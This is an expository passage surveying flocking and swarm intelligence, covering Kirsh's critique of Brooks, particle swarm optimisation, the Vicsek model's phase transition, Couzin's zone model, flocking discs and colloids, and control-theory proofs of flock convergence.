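Kirsh calls behaviour "situation-determined" when a creature can choose a good action using only what it perceives from its current position. In a jigsaw puzzle, for example, a player can tell from the shape of a gap whether a piece fits, and a correct placement never spoils a later one, so the player doesn't need to think ahead. Such behaviour succeeds only where the surroundings offer enough cues and a sensible local move doesn't leave the creature stuck later.

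Kirsh lists five kinds of activity that tend to break these conditions:

- dealing with other agents, because this often requires predicting what they will do
- responding to things beyond the reach of the senses, such as a danger that lies in the future
- seeing a situation from an objective point of view, as in following a recipe or taking advice
- solving problems, such as working out how many sheets of paper will wrap a parcel
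- creative activity that nothing in the surroundings prompts, including much of language

He argues that these activities require concepts. Someone has a concept, in his sense, if they can pick out what several things have in common, suppose that other things share it, and combine the concept with others in thought. Someone with the concept of a dog can work out that hitting a dog would hurt it, although they can't see this from the dog's appearance. Making tea involves both kinds of activity. Pouring and stirring may need only perception, but the host has to know how many guests are coming before putting out the cups.

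A boid constantly deals with other agents, the first item on the list, but it doesn't need to predict their choices. A neighbour's present velocity is a good guide to where it will be a moment later, and the boid can correct a small error at the next step. This method would fail against an opponent that anticipated the boid's moves. A boid cannot handle the second item at all, nor the mazelike shapes that Reynolds conceded would confuse it. Flocking is therefore like the jigsaw puzzle in that it looks impressive but can be done without any concept.

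Kirsh also doubts that skills built in Brooks's way transfer to new tasks. A hand controller tuned to a drink can's red streak and shiny circle offers no obvious way to pick up a coffee cup. The engineer can keep adding layers for new objects, but Kirsh asks where all the prepared responses needed to cope with the variety of a household would come from. His answer is a designer who used concepts to work them out and then built in only the results. Similarly, Reynolds thought of velocity matching as a predictive form of collision avoidance but gave his boids only a formula for it.

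### Brooks's reply

Brooks rejected the charge that his robots had no representation at all. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* (2020) quotes his answer that he had ruled out traditional AI schemes and explicit representations of goals, but that there could be "representations which are partial models of the world". Kirsh had partly anticipated this. He wrote that the robots' wires carry signals that vary with edges and obstacles, and that if this is enough for representation, then Brooks accepts it too, so Kirsh preferred to argue about concepts.

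Brooks's side also has a good answer to the point about the designer. Evolution had no concepts either, yet it built insects with large repertoires of well-adjusted responses, so a mechanism can be systematic without anybody having thought it out. The open question is whether such a process can produce the five activities on Kirsh's list with reasonable resources. Kirsh admitted that nobody could say how far the approach would go until somebody had built machines with hundreds of such procedures waiting to be triggered.

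Kirsh is more persuasive on evolution. Brooks took the late and rapid arrival of human reasoning as evidence that reasoning is easy. Kirsh suggests that it may have developed quickly because creatures that could store and communicate facts could build on what earlier generations had learned, and culture passes on information much faster than genes do. The speed would then show how much concepts and language add. The historical record fits both explanations, so it can't support the claim that building a mechanical insect is most of the work of building human intelligence.

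### Where "swarm intelligence" came from

The term "swarm intelligence", for the idea that a group could be intelligent although its members were not, came from robotics. Beni and Wang (1993), in *Swarm Intelligence in Cellular Robotic Systems*, a talk given in Tuscany in June 1989, described collections of "autonomous, non-synchronized, non-intelligent robots" that cooperate on a global task. The robots were to occupy the cells of a grid and form patterns by interacting with their nearest neighbours. According to Şahin (2005), in *Swarm robotics*, Gerardo Beni coined the term as a "buzz word" for such systems, and researchers on social insects and on optimisation then took it up more eagerly than roboticists did.

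The strongest form of the claim is that intelligence can belong to the group alone. Each robot may be simple, replaceable and nearly identical to the rest, and the group may still do something that would count as intelligent if a single machine did it. The idea also assumed that no central clock tells the robots when to act, whereas the Boids program moves every boid once per frame. Beni later proved that some swarms converge on a result when their timing is partly random but not when their members update strictly all at once or one at a time.

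It is harder to say what makes the group's performance intelligent. Beni was interested in systems whose future nobody can compute before the system reaches it, which is close to Bedau's weak emergence. To be intelligent, the group also has to achieve something.

Social insects supplied better examples. Eric Bonabeau, Marco Dorigo and Guy Theraulaz collected them in *Swarm Intelligence* (1999), which did most to establish the field. Suppose ants can reach food by two branches of a path, one twice as long as the other. At first they choose a branch at random. As they walk, they leave a scented chemical called a pheromone. The ants on the short branch get back sooner, so its scent builds up faster. Later ants tend to follow the stronger scent and add to it. Most ants end up on the short branch, although none has compared the two.

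Dorigo and others turned this into a method for problems such as finding a short round trip through many cities. Simulated ants build complete tours, and the program adds more pheromone to the links of shorter tours and lets all of it evaporate gradually. The program measures each tour to decide how much pheromone to add, whereas in nature the short branch gains its advantage because it takes less time to walk.

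Bonabeau and colleagues proposed that engineers could replace central control and detailed programming with autonomous parts and let the solution emerge. They used "swarm intelligence" for any attempt to design algorithms or problem-solving devices inspired by the collective behaviour of insect colonies and other animal societies. This definition depends on what inspired a method, so a method can satisfy it whether or not the result is intelligent. A later survey by Blum and Gross (2015) accordingly treats swarm intelligence as a subfield of AI.

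Ant trails are also poor support for claims about flocks. The scent stays on the ground after an ant leaves, so it serves as a memory, and it is stronger on routes that have proved better. A flock in Boids leaves no trace, and none of the routes it could take is better than another.

### A flock becomes a search method

The clearest test of whether flocking itself can solve problems came from Kennedy, a social psychologist, and Eberhart, an electrical engineer. Their 1995 paper *Particle Swarm Optimization* describes step by step how they turned a simulated flock into a general method for finding the lowest or highest value of a function.

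They began with birds that could pass through one another. At each step, every bird copied the velocity of its nearest neighbour. The birds moved in sync, but the flock quickly settled on one direction and never changed it. They therefore altered some randomly chosen velocities at every step, which they called "craziness". This made the flock look lifelike again, though they admitted the variation was wholly artificial.

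Kennedy and Eberhart took the idea of giving the birds a destination from the zoologist Frank Heppner, whose simulated birds were attracted to a roost at a known location and circled it until they landed. Kennedy and Eberhart observed that real birds find a new garden feeder within hours without knowing in advance where it is. They placed an imaginary cornfield at one point on the screen and gave each bird its distance from the field but not the direction. Each bird remembered the best position it had found and had access to the best position found by any member of the flock. The program nudged the bird's velocity towards both.

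With strong nudges, the flock of usually 15 to 30 birds seemed to be "sucked violently into the cornfield". With weak nudges, it swirled around the target, swung out in synchronised subgroups and finally landed.

Next they removed parts to see which ones the search needed. Without craziness, the search worked just as well and the flock looked just as realistic. Without velocity matching, the search found the target slightly faster, though the movement looked different. "The flock is now a swarm", they wrote. The search needed both kinds of remembered position. When the pull toward a bird's own best position was much stronger, isolated birds wandered too much, and when the pull toward the group's best was much stronger, the flock rushed too early to a spot that was only better than its surroundings.

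### One step of the search

The birds had by now become particles, which can move through a space with any number of dimensions. Particle $i$ has position $x_i$, velocity $v_i$ and a personal best position $p_i$. The best position that any particle has found is $g$. The version that Kennedy and Eberhart settled on is

$$v_i(t+1) = v_i(t) + 2r_1\,(p_i - x_i(t)) + 2r_2\,(g - x_i(t)), \qquad x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + v_i(t+1).$$

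The program draws new random values between 0 and 1 for $r_1$ and $r_2$ each time. The factor of 2 gives each pull an average strength of 1, so particles fly past their target about half the time. The loop is the same as in Boids except for the steering term.

Suppose the task is to find the lowest point of $f(x) = (x-3)^2$, which is at $x = 3$. A particle has just moved from 7 to 8, so its velocity is +1. The value of $f$ was 16 at 7 and is 25 at 8, which makes 7 its personal best. Another particle has found $x = 5$, where $f$ is 4, and that is the group's best. If the random numbers are $r_1 = 0.5$ and $r_2 = 0.75$, the new velocity is

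$$1 + 2(0.5)(7-8) + 2(0.75)(5-8) = 1 - 1 - 4.5 = -4.5.$$

The particle jumps to 3.5, where $f$ is 0.25. It has flown past the group's best position and reached a better one, which becomes both its own best and the group's. At the next step, the other particles will be pulled towards 3.5. This particle won't be pulled, because it is already at both best positions, but its velocity will carry it on to −1. It will come back from there after sampling a new region.

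Kennedy and Eberhart tried the search without this momentum and found it "quite ineffective" at finding the best point overall. Without momentum, the particle in the example would stop at 3.5 until another particle found something better. Another version replaced the two random pulls with a single pull towards the midpoint between the two best positions. It tended to converge on that midpoint whether or not the midpoint was a good solution.

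They tested the full method on the weights of small neural networks, the numbers that determine how a network responds to its input. One network had to output "yes" when exactly one of its two inputs was on. It had 13 weights, so each particle was a point in a 13-dimensional space. Twenty particles reached the required accuracy in an average of 30.7 steps, or a little over 600 trial settings of the weights. On a standard test function with many misleading low points, the swarm found the best one in every run.

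They also reported, on thinner evidence, that it trained networks as effectively as backpropagation, the usual method, which follows the slope of the error. For a network that classified iris flowers, they reported that the swarm took an average of 284 passes but gave no matching figure for backpropagation. On recordings of brain waves, the swarm-trained network got 92 percent of new cases right, compared with 89 percent for the network trained by backpropagation. They presented this result as an informal indication.

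### How much of the flock was left

Particle swarm optimisation, which solves real problems, descends from simulations of flocks. Its success is little evidence that flocking is a form of problem solving, because hardly anything of Boids remained in the method by the time it worked well.

| | Boids | Kennedy and Eberhart's first flock | Their final search method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | yes | none | none |
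| Alignment | with flockmates in range | with one nearest neighbour | none |
| Attraction | to the centre of nearby flockmates | none | to the particle's own best position and the group's |
| Memory | none | none | one best position per particle |
| Measure of success | none | none | a function that the user supplies |

The search depends on the two additions in the bottom rows. Scholarpedia's *Particle Swarm Optimization* begins its statement of the standard algorithm with a function to be minimised, and without one the particles have nothing to search for. If $f$ has the same value everywhere, no position improves on another, so each particle's best remains its starting position and the swarm swings about arbitrary points. The function alone determines what the swarm searches for, so if the user replaces $(x-3)^2$ with $(x+3)^2$, the same particles gather near −3 instead of 3.

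The original particle swarm method also drops the restriction that makes Boids interesting, which is that each boid responds only to its neighbours. Every particle can immediately use the best position found by any member of the group, however far away that member is. Reynolds had made his flocks more lifelike by removing this sort of global information. Later variants of the particle swarm method let a particle use only the best position found by a few others that the program links to it.

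Interaction still explains part of the method's success. Each particle uses discoveries made by others, and the search suffered when that influence was too weak. The method also works on many functions without a redesign, which is some evidence of intelligence on Legg and Hutter's account but little on Chollet's, because the swarm carries nothing over from one function to the next. Since the search improved when Kennedy and Eberhart removed the formation, the method's success doesn't support the idea that moving in formation makes a group search well, but it does support the idea that a group searches well when its members share what they find.

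They correctly stated that the algorithm "stands without metaphorical support". They were less careful elsewhere, when they asked why social behaviour is so widespread among animals and answered, "Because it optimizes." A method that works in a computer can't establish why animals live in groups, which may have as much to do with predators or mating as with search.

Kennedy and Eberhart's better argument for a link with real animals came from the biologist E. O. Wilson, who had suggested in 1975 that fish in a school can benefit from all the other members' discoveries about food. Sharing would help most when food lies in scattered, unpredictable patches. Fish, unlike boids, can remember where they have fed and tell food from empty water, so they already have the abilities that Kennedy and Eberhart had to add to their simulation. It would take experiments on fish to show whether they use these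 abilities to learn from each other's discoveries.

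## Physicists find the least that flocking needs (1995 to 2013)

In 1995, the year Kennedy and Eberhart removed parts of a simulated flock to find out what a search needs, the physicists Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues did something similar for flocking itself. *Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles* keeps Reynolds' alignment rule and drops his other two. Its "birds" are points that can pass through one another and are not pulled towards the group. Physicists call this a self-propelled particle model, because the points move at a set speed and turn by a fixed rule plus noise.

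The program works like this:

1. Scatter $N$ points at random over a square with sides of length $L$, and give each a random heading. The square wraps round, so a point that leaves on the right comes back in on the left.
2. For each point, average the headings of all the points within a distance $r$, including its own.
3. Add a random angle between $-\eta/2$ and $\eta/2$ to get the new heading.
4. Move every point a distance $v$ and go back to step 2.

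In symbols, point $i$ with heading $\theta_i$ follows

$$\theta_i(t+1) = \langle \theta(t) \rangle_r + \Delta\theta_i, \qquad x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + v_i(t),$$

where $\Delta\theta_i$ is the random angle and the velocity $v_i$ always has length $v$. The average needs some care. The plain average of 350 degrees and 10 degrees is 180, which is exactly the wrong way. The program therefore averages the sines and cosines of the headings and takes the direction they give, in this case 0.

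To tell whether the points have formed a flock, Vicsek and colleagues measured the polarisation, the length of the average heading vector:

$$\varphi = \frac{1}{N}\left|\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\cos\theta_i, \sin\theta_i)\right|.$$

For example, four agents with headings of 0, 0, 90 and 180 degrees have the arrows (1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). These add up to (1, 1), which is about 1.41 long. Dividing that length by four gives a polarisation of about 0.35.

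Whether a polarisation of 0.35 is a sign of order depends on the number of agents. The sum of $N$ random arrows is typically about $\sqrt{N}$ long, so random headings give a polarisation of around $1/\sqrt{N}$. That is 0.5 for four agents, so 0.35 would be no evidence of order, but it is only 0.01 for 10,000 agents, where 0.35 would be strong evidence that the agents influence one another.

### From disorder to order

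Vicsek and colleagues simulated 300 points moving in squares of different sizes, with different amounts of noise. In a large square with little noise, the points form separate groups, each with its own direction. In a small square with a lot of noise, they move almost at random, though neighbours' directions are slightly correlated. If the noise in the small square is low, all 300 end up moving the same way.

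Polarisation rises when the noise falls or the density rises. Higher density helps because each point averages over more neighbours, whose errors partly cancel. The rule treats all directions alike, so the common heading depends only on the random starting positions and noise.

Physicists recognised that the Vicsek model resembles a magnet. Each atom in iron acts as a small magnet that tends to line up with its neighbours, while heat disturbs this alignment. Below a critical temperature, the atoms line up in one direction and the iron is magnetic. In the Vicsek model, the alignment rule corresponds to the magnetic force and noise corresponds to heat.

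The model contains the minimum needed to produce a common heading, but it would not hold a flock together in open air. The points stay near each other only because the square they move in wraps around. Without that they would drift apart, and they would need something like cohesion to form a group with its own edge.

### Gradual or abrupt?

Some phase changes are abrupt. When water boils, liquid and steam exist side by side, with nothing in between. Others are gradual: as iron warms up, its magnetism shrinks smoothly to zero. Vicsek and colleagues concluded that flocking belongs with the magnet. Just below a critical noise $\eta_c$, they found

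$$\varphi \sim (\eta_c - \eta)^{0.45}.$$

Under this formula, polarisation falls without a jump, by about 27 percent each time the distance to the critical noise is halved. Their simulations used between 40 and 10,000 points. The formula held over a wider range in larger systems, and they thought that "only an extremely unusual crossover" could change this tendency.

In 2004, Grégoire and Chaté argued in *Onset of collective and cohesive motion* that the smoothness came from simulating too few points. They first changed where the noise enters the model. In the original model, each point calculates the average heading exactly, and the noise is then added to its steering. They added the noise to its readings of its neighbours' headings instead. With this change, the polarisation jumped even in a system of about 2,000 points. With the original noise, the transition looked smooth at that size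 but also became abrupt in much larger systems.

One of their tests used a quantity called the Binder cumulant, which they computed from the polarisation at many moments of a run:

$$G = 1 - \frac{\langle\varphi^4\rangle}{3\langle\varphi^2\rangle^2}.$$

The angle brackets denote averages over time. If the polarisation is steady, $G$ is 2/3, and if the headings are random, it is 1/3. Suppose instead that the system switches between two states, with a polarisation of 0.8 for a quarter of the time and near 0 for the rest. Then $\langle\varphi^2\rangle$ is 0.16, $\langle\varphi^4\rangle$ is about 0.10, and $G$ is −1/3. A dip below zero therefore indicates an abrupt change, and Grégoire and Chaté found such a dip, which appeared only as the system grew.

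The cause is a dense band of points that forms only in large systems. Where points crowd together, each averages over more neighbours, so a crowd is more orderly than its surroundings. An orderly crowd moves together and sweeps up stray points, which makes it denser still. The resulting band travels through a sparse, disordered gas of other points, and the two coexist much as steam and water do. In a small square they cannot separate properly, so the polarisation seems to change smoothly.

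Vicsek's group and another team disputed the result, and Grégoire, Chaté and others answered in *Collective motion of self-propelled particles interacting without cohesion* (2007). *Phase transitions in swarming systems* (2009) reported a gradual change with up to 131,044 slow-moving points. As late as 2025, Sar and colleagues wrote that the answer depended on the size of the system and the speed of the points.

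The largest simulations favour Grégoire and Chaté. In *Phase Diagram of the Two-Dimensional Vicsek Model*, Duan, Chaté and colleagues (2026) simulated systems of more than 400 million points and described a change in two steps. As the noise falls, bands first appear in the gas, then give way to a uniform flock. The region of the phase diagram with bands has two parts, and in one of them large pieces of uniform flock travel among crossing bands.

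Whether the change to flocking is abrupt or gradual may also depend on how a model defines each point's neighbours. In *Relevance of Metric-Free Interactions in Flocking Phenomena*, Ginelli and Chaté (2010) gave each point a topological neighbourhood, which consists of the points immediately around it, however far away. A point in a sparse region then still has neighbours to follow, so low density no longer causes disorder. They saw no bands, even with about a million points, and concluded that the change was gradual. But *Fluctuation-Induced First Order Transition to Collective Motion* (2024) finds an abrupt change in topological models too.

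Everyone in this dispute accepted that alignment alone can produce order. They disagreed about what happens as the number of points goes to infinity. No simulation reaches that limit, and real flocks are far from it. For a flock of a few hundred birds, the smooth curve of 1995 may well be the better description. The dispute is mainly a warning about method, and it still applies. *Generalized particle systems* (2026) could not determine whether the change was gradual or abrupt with up to 4,096 agents.

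### Why walking is easier than pointing

Vicsek's result surprised physicists for another reason. A theorem named after David Mermin and Herbert Wagner seemed to rule it out.

If everyone in a huge crowd standing in a field points in some direction and copies the people next to them with small mistakes, neighbours will nearly agree. But the mistakes add up with distance, so two people far enough apart will point in unrelated directions. The theorem proves this for physical systems that are spread over a flat surface and in equilibrium, meaning they have settled at some temperature and no energy flows through them. If their parts interact only over short distances and can point in any direction, they cannot keep a common direction across an arbitrarily large area at any temperature above absolute zero. The Vicsek model becomes such a system if its points stop moving and only change their headings.

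Later in 1995, Tu and Toner explained in *How birds fly together* how a moving flock avoids this. They modelled the flock as a fluid with a density and velocity at each point, and found that it keeps a common direction however large it is, which physicists call long-range order. In *Why walking is easier than pointing*, Toner (2018) writes that a very large group of organisms on a surface can quite easily all move the same way, even though they cannot all point the same way.

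The reason is that moving birds change neighbours. A bird whose heading is slightly off drifts sideways relative to the others and meets birds it would not have met if they had all stayed in place. Two birds that start far apart can therefore influence each other later, although each responds only to those nearby. This spreads corrections further than they could travel in a stationary crowd. In a fuller paper in 1998, Toner and Tu called this "a sort of 'negative feedback'", because errors in heading improve the mixing that then suppresses them.

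This does not break the theorem, which covers only systems in equilibrium. A flock is not in equilibrium, since its members constantly use energy to keep moving. That condition matters because *Hohenberg-Mermin-Wagner type theorems for equilibrium models of flocking* (2020) extends the prohibition to flocking models that are in equilibrium.

Tu and Toner believed they had exact values for the numbers that describe how disturbances in a flock grow and fade with distance. Chen, Jentsch and colleagues, including Toner, showed in *The inconvenient truth about flocks* (2025) that several such claims were wrong, and that no exact relations between these numbers are available when the number of flock members is fixed. *On the Renormalization Group Flow of Active Flocks* (2026) describes a renewed debate about the conditions under which long-range order lasts.

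The order can also be fragile. In a simulated flock moving steadily in one direction, Duan and colleagues turned a small patch of points to face the other way. The patch died out when the noise was weak, but with stronger noise it grew from only 32 by 5 units, in an area of 38,400 by 9,600, into a front that moved against the flock and kept expanding. The companion paper, *Coexistence phase of the two-dimensional Vicsek model* (Duan, Chaté and colleagues, 2026), reports that a local disturbance can also destroy patterns of travelling bands.

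### Three zones and four kinds of group

Biologists wanted a model in which groups stayed together by themselves and showed more than one kind of order. In *Collective Memory and Spatial Sorting in Animal Groups* (2002), Couzin, Krause and colleagues returned to the older approach of Aoki and Reynolds. Each simulated animal moves in three dimensions at constant speed. Like other models that follow Aoki's, this one surrounds each animal with zones, here called repulsion, orientation (where it aligns with neighbours) and attraction. Repulsion overrides the other two, and an animal with neighbours in both outer zones averages the two directions.

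The animal cannot detect anything in a cone behind it, has a limited turning speed, and makes a random error in each turn. The program updates every animal ten times per simulated second, to match the reaction time of fish.

In groups of 100, Couzin and colleagues kept the repulsion zone the same and varied the widths of the other two zones. They measured polarisation and how strongly each group rotated about its centre. The groups took four forms, with sharp changes between them.

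| Group | Polarisation | Rotation | When it forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm | low | low | little or no orientation zone |
| Torus, a ring circling an empty middle | low | high | narrow orientation zone, wide attraction zone |
| Dynamic parallel group | high | low | medium orientation zone, medium or wide attraction zone |
| Highly parallel group | very high | low | wide orientation zone |

Mosquitoes form swarms, and barracuda, jack and tuna sometimes circle in a torus. In the dynamic parallel group, members keep changing places as they travel, much as birds in a flock do. Polarisation alone is not enough to measure order. A perfect ring of circling fish has a polarisation of zero, because for every fish heading north another heads south.

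Animals in the model can also become sorted by position without sensing where they are in the group. Faster animals tend to end up at the front, and those that tolerate closer neighbours than the rest drift towards the front and the centre. A hungry fish that appears to be heading for the front of the school may therefore only have changed how it responds to its neighbours.

### What sort of memory?

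The most discussed result came from changing the orientation zone gradually during a run. The repulsion zone had a radius of 1 and the attraction zone reached out to 14. When Couzin and colleagues widened the orientation zone from 1, the swarm became a torus at around 1.5 and a parallel group beyond 2.5. When they narrowed the zone again, the group stayed parallel down to about 1.5, then collapsed into a swarm without forming a torus.

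At a radius of 2, the same animals with the same rules circle if the zone has been growing and travel if it has been shrinking. Couzin and colleagues called this collective memory, because the group's behaviour depends on its history even though no individual has a record of it.

Physicists call such dependence on history hysteresis, and a magnet is the standard example. A steel needle placed in a strong magnetic field that points north stays magnetised towards the north after the field is removed. If the field had pointed south, the needle would stay magnetised towards the south, even though the conditions afterwards would be the same. Neighbouring atoms hold one another in alignment, so the needle stays magnetised without any single atom storing a record of the field.

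The school works in much the same way. In a torus, each fish follows neighbours that are curving round, so it keeps curving too. In a parallel group, its neighbours are going straight, so it does the same. The memory consists only of the fish's present positions and headings, so scrambling them would erase it. Unlike the needle, which stays magnetised without using energy, the torus lasts only as long as the fish keep swimming.

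This memory is also very small. An observer who finds the group circling at a radius of 2 can infer that the zone was recently narrower, but very little else. The simulations ran for 2,000 steps at each setting, a little over three minutes of simulated time, so they do not show how long the group would retain this information.

Still, hysteresis can store useful information, as it does on a magnetic hard disk. A school that tightened its formation when a predator appeared might stay tight for a while after the predator left, which might protect it. Couzin (2009), in *Collective cognition in animal groups*, compares the effect to networks of nerve cells that can settle into several stable states, a suggested mechanism for memory in the brain. He wrote that whether animal groups benefit in a similar way was "currently untested". Without evidence that a group uses the stored information, "memory"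 means no more here than it does for the needle. Grégoire and Chaté also found hysteresis in the Vicsek model, whose points only average headings.

### Flocks of discs and beads

All these models still describe their points as if the points perceived their neighbours. Vicsek and colleagues suggested in 1995 that their model might also apply to discs floating on an air table. In *Collective Motion of Vibrated Polar Disks* (2010), Deseigne, Dauchot and Chaté got metal discs to flock.

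Each disc was 4 millimetres across and had two "legs", an off-centre metal tip on one side and a rubber skate on the other. Deseigne and colleagues placed 890 discs between two glass plates and shook them up and down 115 times a second. The legs respond differently to the shaking, so a disc creeps forward in the direction it faces at about a centimetre per second. When two discs collide, they usually bounce off each other several times and end up facing roughly the same way, so the collisions have the same effect as the alignment rule.

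The strength of the shaking set the amount of noise. With strong shaking, a disc soon lost its direction and no flock formed. Gentler shaking let a disc travel more than a hundred times its own width before turning round, and streams and swirls as large as the arena appeared.

To test whether the table was simply pushing all the discs the same way, Deseigne and colleagues repeated the experiment with discs of the same metal and size but without the legs. These discs did not flock at any strength of shaking, which ruled out that explanation.

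They also tested Toner and Tu's prediction that the number of particles in a region varies more in a flock than in an ordinary gas. In a gas, a region that holds ten times as many particles on average has ten times the variance in their number. Among the discs, the variance grew about 28 times, compared with a predicted 40 or so for a very large system. But the flocks kept breaking up against the walls, and the measured region held only about 160 discs at a time, so the experiment could not settle whether flocking begins gradually or abruptly.

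In *Emergence of macroscopic directed motion in populations of motile colloids* (2013), Bricard, Caussin and colleagues put millions of plastic beads, each about 5 thousandths of a millimetre wide, into an oily liquid between two glass slides and applied an electric field. Above a certain strength, the field makes each bead spin and roll along the glass in a random direction. They confined the beads to a tiny racetrack to give them room to travel.

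When beads covered less than 0.3 percent of the surface, they rolled in all directions. Above that, a dense band formed and ran round the track through a gas of disordered beads, as in large simulations of the Vicsek model. Above about 2 percent, the whole population rolled the same way. The beads align mainly because each one stirs the liquid as it rolls and the flow turns its neighbours. In a squarish chamber, the beads circled in a single large vortex, so a group can circle even if its members are nothing like fish.

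A bead on its own rolls in a random direction, so the common direction comes from interactions between beads. The experimenters supplied the energy, the beads and the track. The beads are not agents in the sense used here, because they do not sense anything or choose what to do. Later simulations produced flocking without any tendency to turn towards a neighbour's heading. In *Collective dynamics of chemo-mechanical colloidal chains with active tips* (2026), linked pairs of chemically active particles flock because they repel one another.

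### What follows about animals

If shaken discs can move in the same direction, then animals doing so is no evidence that they think, individually or as a group. High polarisation is about what we should expect whether or not the members have minds, so observing it shouldn't change our opinion much. The same goes for sharp changes between kinds of group and for dependence on history.

The fact that discs can flock does not show that flocking animals are equally mindless. In Tu and Toner's theory, a large class of different rules for individuals leads to the same behaviour in a large enough flock, so the flock's overall motion is a poor guide to what goes on inside its members. A starling may have to pick out its neighbours by eye against a moving background and judge which way each is heading, while a bead is just turned by the liquid, but a physicist who recorded only the average heading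 could not tell the two apart.

The discs also don't show that animals follow the Vicsek rule, and later experiments with locusts counted against it. Evidence of cognition would have to come from something shaken discs don't do, such as following the few group members that have learned where the food is.

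## Engineers design flocks that do a job (2003 to 2026)

An engineer who sends drones to search a field needs them to stay together, avoid collisions and reach the right field, and wants to be sure before take-off that they will. From 2003 onwards, control theorists, who study how to make machines behave predictably, looked for local rules that they could prove would produce this behaviour.

### When headings are bound to agree

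In *Coordination of Groups of Mobile Autonomous Agents Using Nearest Neighbor Rules*, Jadbabaie, Lin and Morse (2003) studied a noise-free version of the Vicsek rule, in which each agent adopts the average heading of the agents around it. They described the flock at each step as a network in which neighbouring agents are linked. They proved that all the headings converge to a single value if the network is connected at every step, meaning that any agent can be reached from any other by following links.

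Moving agents constantly gain and lose neighbours, so this condition is too strict to be of much use. Jadbabaie and colleagues therefore proved a second result with a weaker condition. Agents are "linked together" across an interval if all the links that exist at any time during it, combined into one network, connect every agent to the rest, directly or through others. The headings still converge if the whole run divides into consecutive intervals of this kind, with a limit on how long any of them lasts.

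For example, suppose B flies back and forth between A and C, so that it is a neighbour of A at odd steps and of C at even steps. The headings, in degrees, change like this:

| Step | Neighbours | A | B | C | Widest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 | 30 | 90 | 90 |
| 1 | A and B | 15 | 15 | 90 | 75 |
| 2 | B and C | 15 | 52.5 | 52.5 | 37.5 |
| 3 | A and B | 33.8 | 33.8 | 52.5 | 18.8 |
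| 4 | B and C | 33.8 | 43.1 | 43.1 | 9.4 |

The gap goes on halving, and all three headings approach 40 degrees, although A and C are never neighbours and the network is never connected at any one moment. Each new heading is an average of old ones, so the gap can't grow, and it shrinks whenever the links carry A's heading to C or C's to A. (Jadbabaie and colleagues use the plain average of the headings, which can point the wrong way, so the theorem guarantees agreement but not a sensible direction.)

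*Multi-agent coordination using nearest neighbor rules* later removed the limit on the length of the intervals, requiring only that the links occurring after any given moment, taken together, connect all the agents.

An engineer can't check either condition before take-off, because both depend on what happens during the flight. The agents' headings affect where they fly, and therefore which agents are neighbours. Jadbabaie and colleagues deliberately ignored this dependence because it would have made the analysis too difficult. Since the Vicsek rule has no cohesion, two agents that part early may never meet again.

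To choose the group's direction as well, they added a leader that flies on a fixed heading and ignores the other agents. The followers keep the same rule and count the leader as one more neighbour when it is in range. If the links connect all the followers to the leader often enough, every heading converges to the leader's. An engineer can then steer the group through a single agent.

### How quickly influence may fade

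Cucker and Smale (2007), in *Emergent Behavior in Flocks*, wanted a guarantee that depended only on how the flock starts. In their model, each bird moves its velocity towards the velocities of all the others, and nearer birds count for more:

$$v_i(t+1) = v_i(t) + \sum_j a_{ij}\,\big(v_j(t) - v_i(t)\big), \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{K}{\left(\sigma^2 + \|x_i - x_j\|^2\right)^{\beta}}.$$

$K$ sets the strength of the influence, $\sigma$ keeps it finite when two birds meet, and the exponent $\beta$ sets how quickly it fades with distance. At a large distance $d$, the influence is roughly $K/d^{2\beta}$, so doubling the distance halves the influence if $\beta$ is 1/2 and quarters it if $\beta$ is 1.

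The critical value is 1/2. If $\beta$ is smaller, the birds always converge to a common velocity and stay within a bounded distance of one another, wherever they start and however fast they are flying. If $\beta$ is 1/2 or more, Cucker and Smale could guarantee this only for flocks that start with similar enough velocities and, above 1/2, close enough together. (When the birds adjust in steps, $K$ must also be small. They give an example of two birds that correct so strongly that the difference between their velocities never shrinks.)

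Two birds on a line are enough to explain the threshold. In *Emergent dynamics of the Cucker-Smale flocking model and its variants*, Choi, Ha and Li (2016) use a slightly simpler formula for the influence, $\psi(d)$, and let the birds adjust continuously. If the birds are a distance $x$ apart and separating at speed $v$, then

$$dv = -K\,\psi(x)\,dx.$$

Each extra metre of separation therefore reduces the speed at which they move apart by an amount that depends only on the distance between them. The total possible reduction in that speed is the area under the influence curve from the starting distance to infinity.

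Suppose $K$ is 1, the birds start 1 unit apart, and the influence is $1/(1+d)^2$, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of 1. The area under the influence curve beyond that starting distance is 0.5, so the birds' separation speed can fall by at most 0.5. Birds that start separating at a speed of 0.4 stop separating when they are 9 units apart and fly on together. Birds that start at 0.6 slow towards 0.1 but never stop separating. If the influence is instead $1/(1+d)$, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of 1/2, the area is infinite, and the faster pair stops separating at only 2.6 units apart. Choi and colleagues give a theorem of the same form for whole flocks. It shows that flocking is also certain when $\beta$ is exactly 1/2, a case that Cucker and Smale had left conditional.

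The guarantee requires every bird to respond to every other bird at any distance, so the rule is not local, and Cucker and Smale acknowledged that they were idealising. A radio with a maximum range provides only a finite amount of braking, so a real group of drones falls on the conditional side of the threshold. The model also has no separation rule, so birds can collide.

*Unidirectional Entropic Solutions of the Pressureless Euler Alignment System* (2026) proves that agents all moving along one direction can form a flock even if each gets no information from those in a cylinder around it, provided it gets enough from those outside. As in the 2003 theorems, flocking depends on whether influence can get from any agent to any other, either directly or through other agents.

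### Why flocks break up

Olfati-Saber (2004), in *Flocking for Multi-Agent Dynamic Systems*, a report that became a journal article in 2006, brought back separation and cohesion. The steering of each agent is the sum of three terms:

$$u_i = \text{spacing}_i + \text{alignment}_i + \text{goal}_i.$$

The spacing term pushes an agent away from neighbours closer than a chosen distance and pulls it towards those farther away, up to the limit of its sensing range. The alignment term matches the agent's velocity to its neighbours' velocities. Olfati-Saber showed that these two terms together contain all three of Reynolds' rules.

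Without the goal term, a flock of more than about ten agents with typical starting positions usually breaks into separate groups. Agents in each group have the right spacing and a common velocity, so the rules don't change their motion. Once two groups are out of sensing range, no force acts between them. If their velocities differ by one metre per second, they will be 60 metres farther apart a minute later.

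In *Stable Flocking of Mobile Agents, Part I*, Tanner, Jadbabaie and Pappas (2003) proved that a flock stays together, reaches a common heading and avoids collisions. Their proof assumes a fixed network of neighbours, in which links cannot break when agents drift apart.

Olfati-Saber's remedy was to give all the agents the same target, with position $q_r$ and velocity $p_r$. An agent with position $q_i$ and velocity $p_i$ then has the goal term

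$$\text{goal}_i = -c_1\,(q_i - q_r) - c_2\,(p_i - p_r).$$

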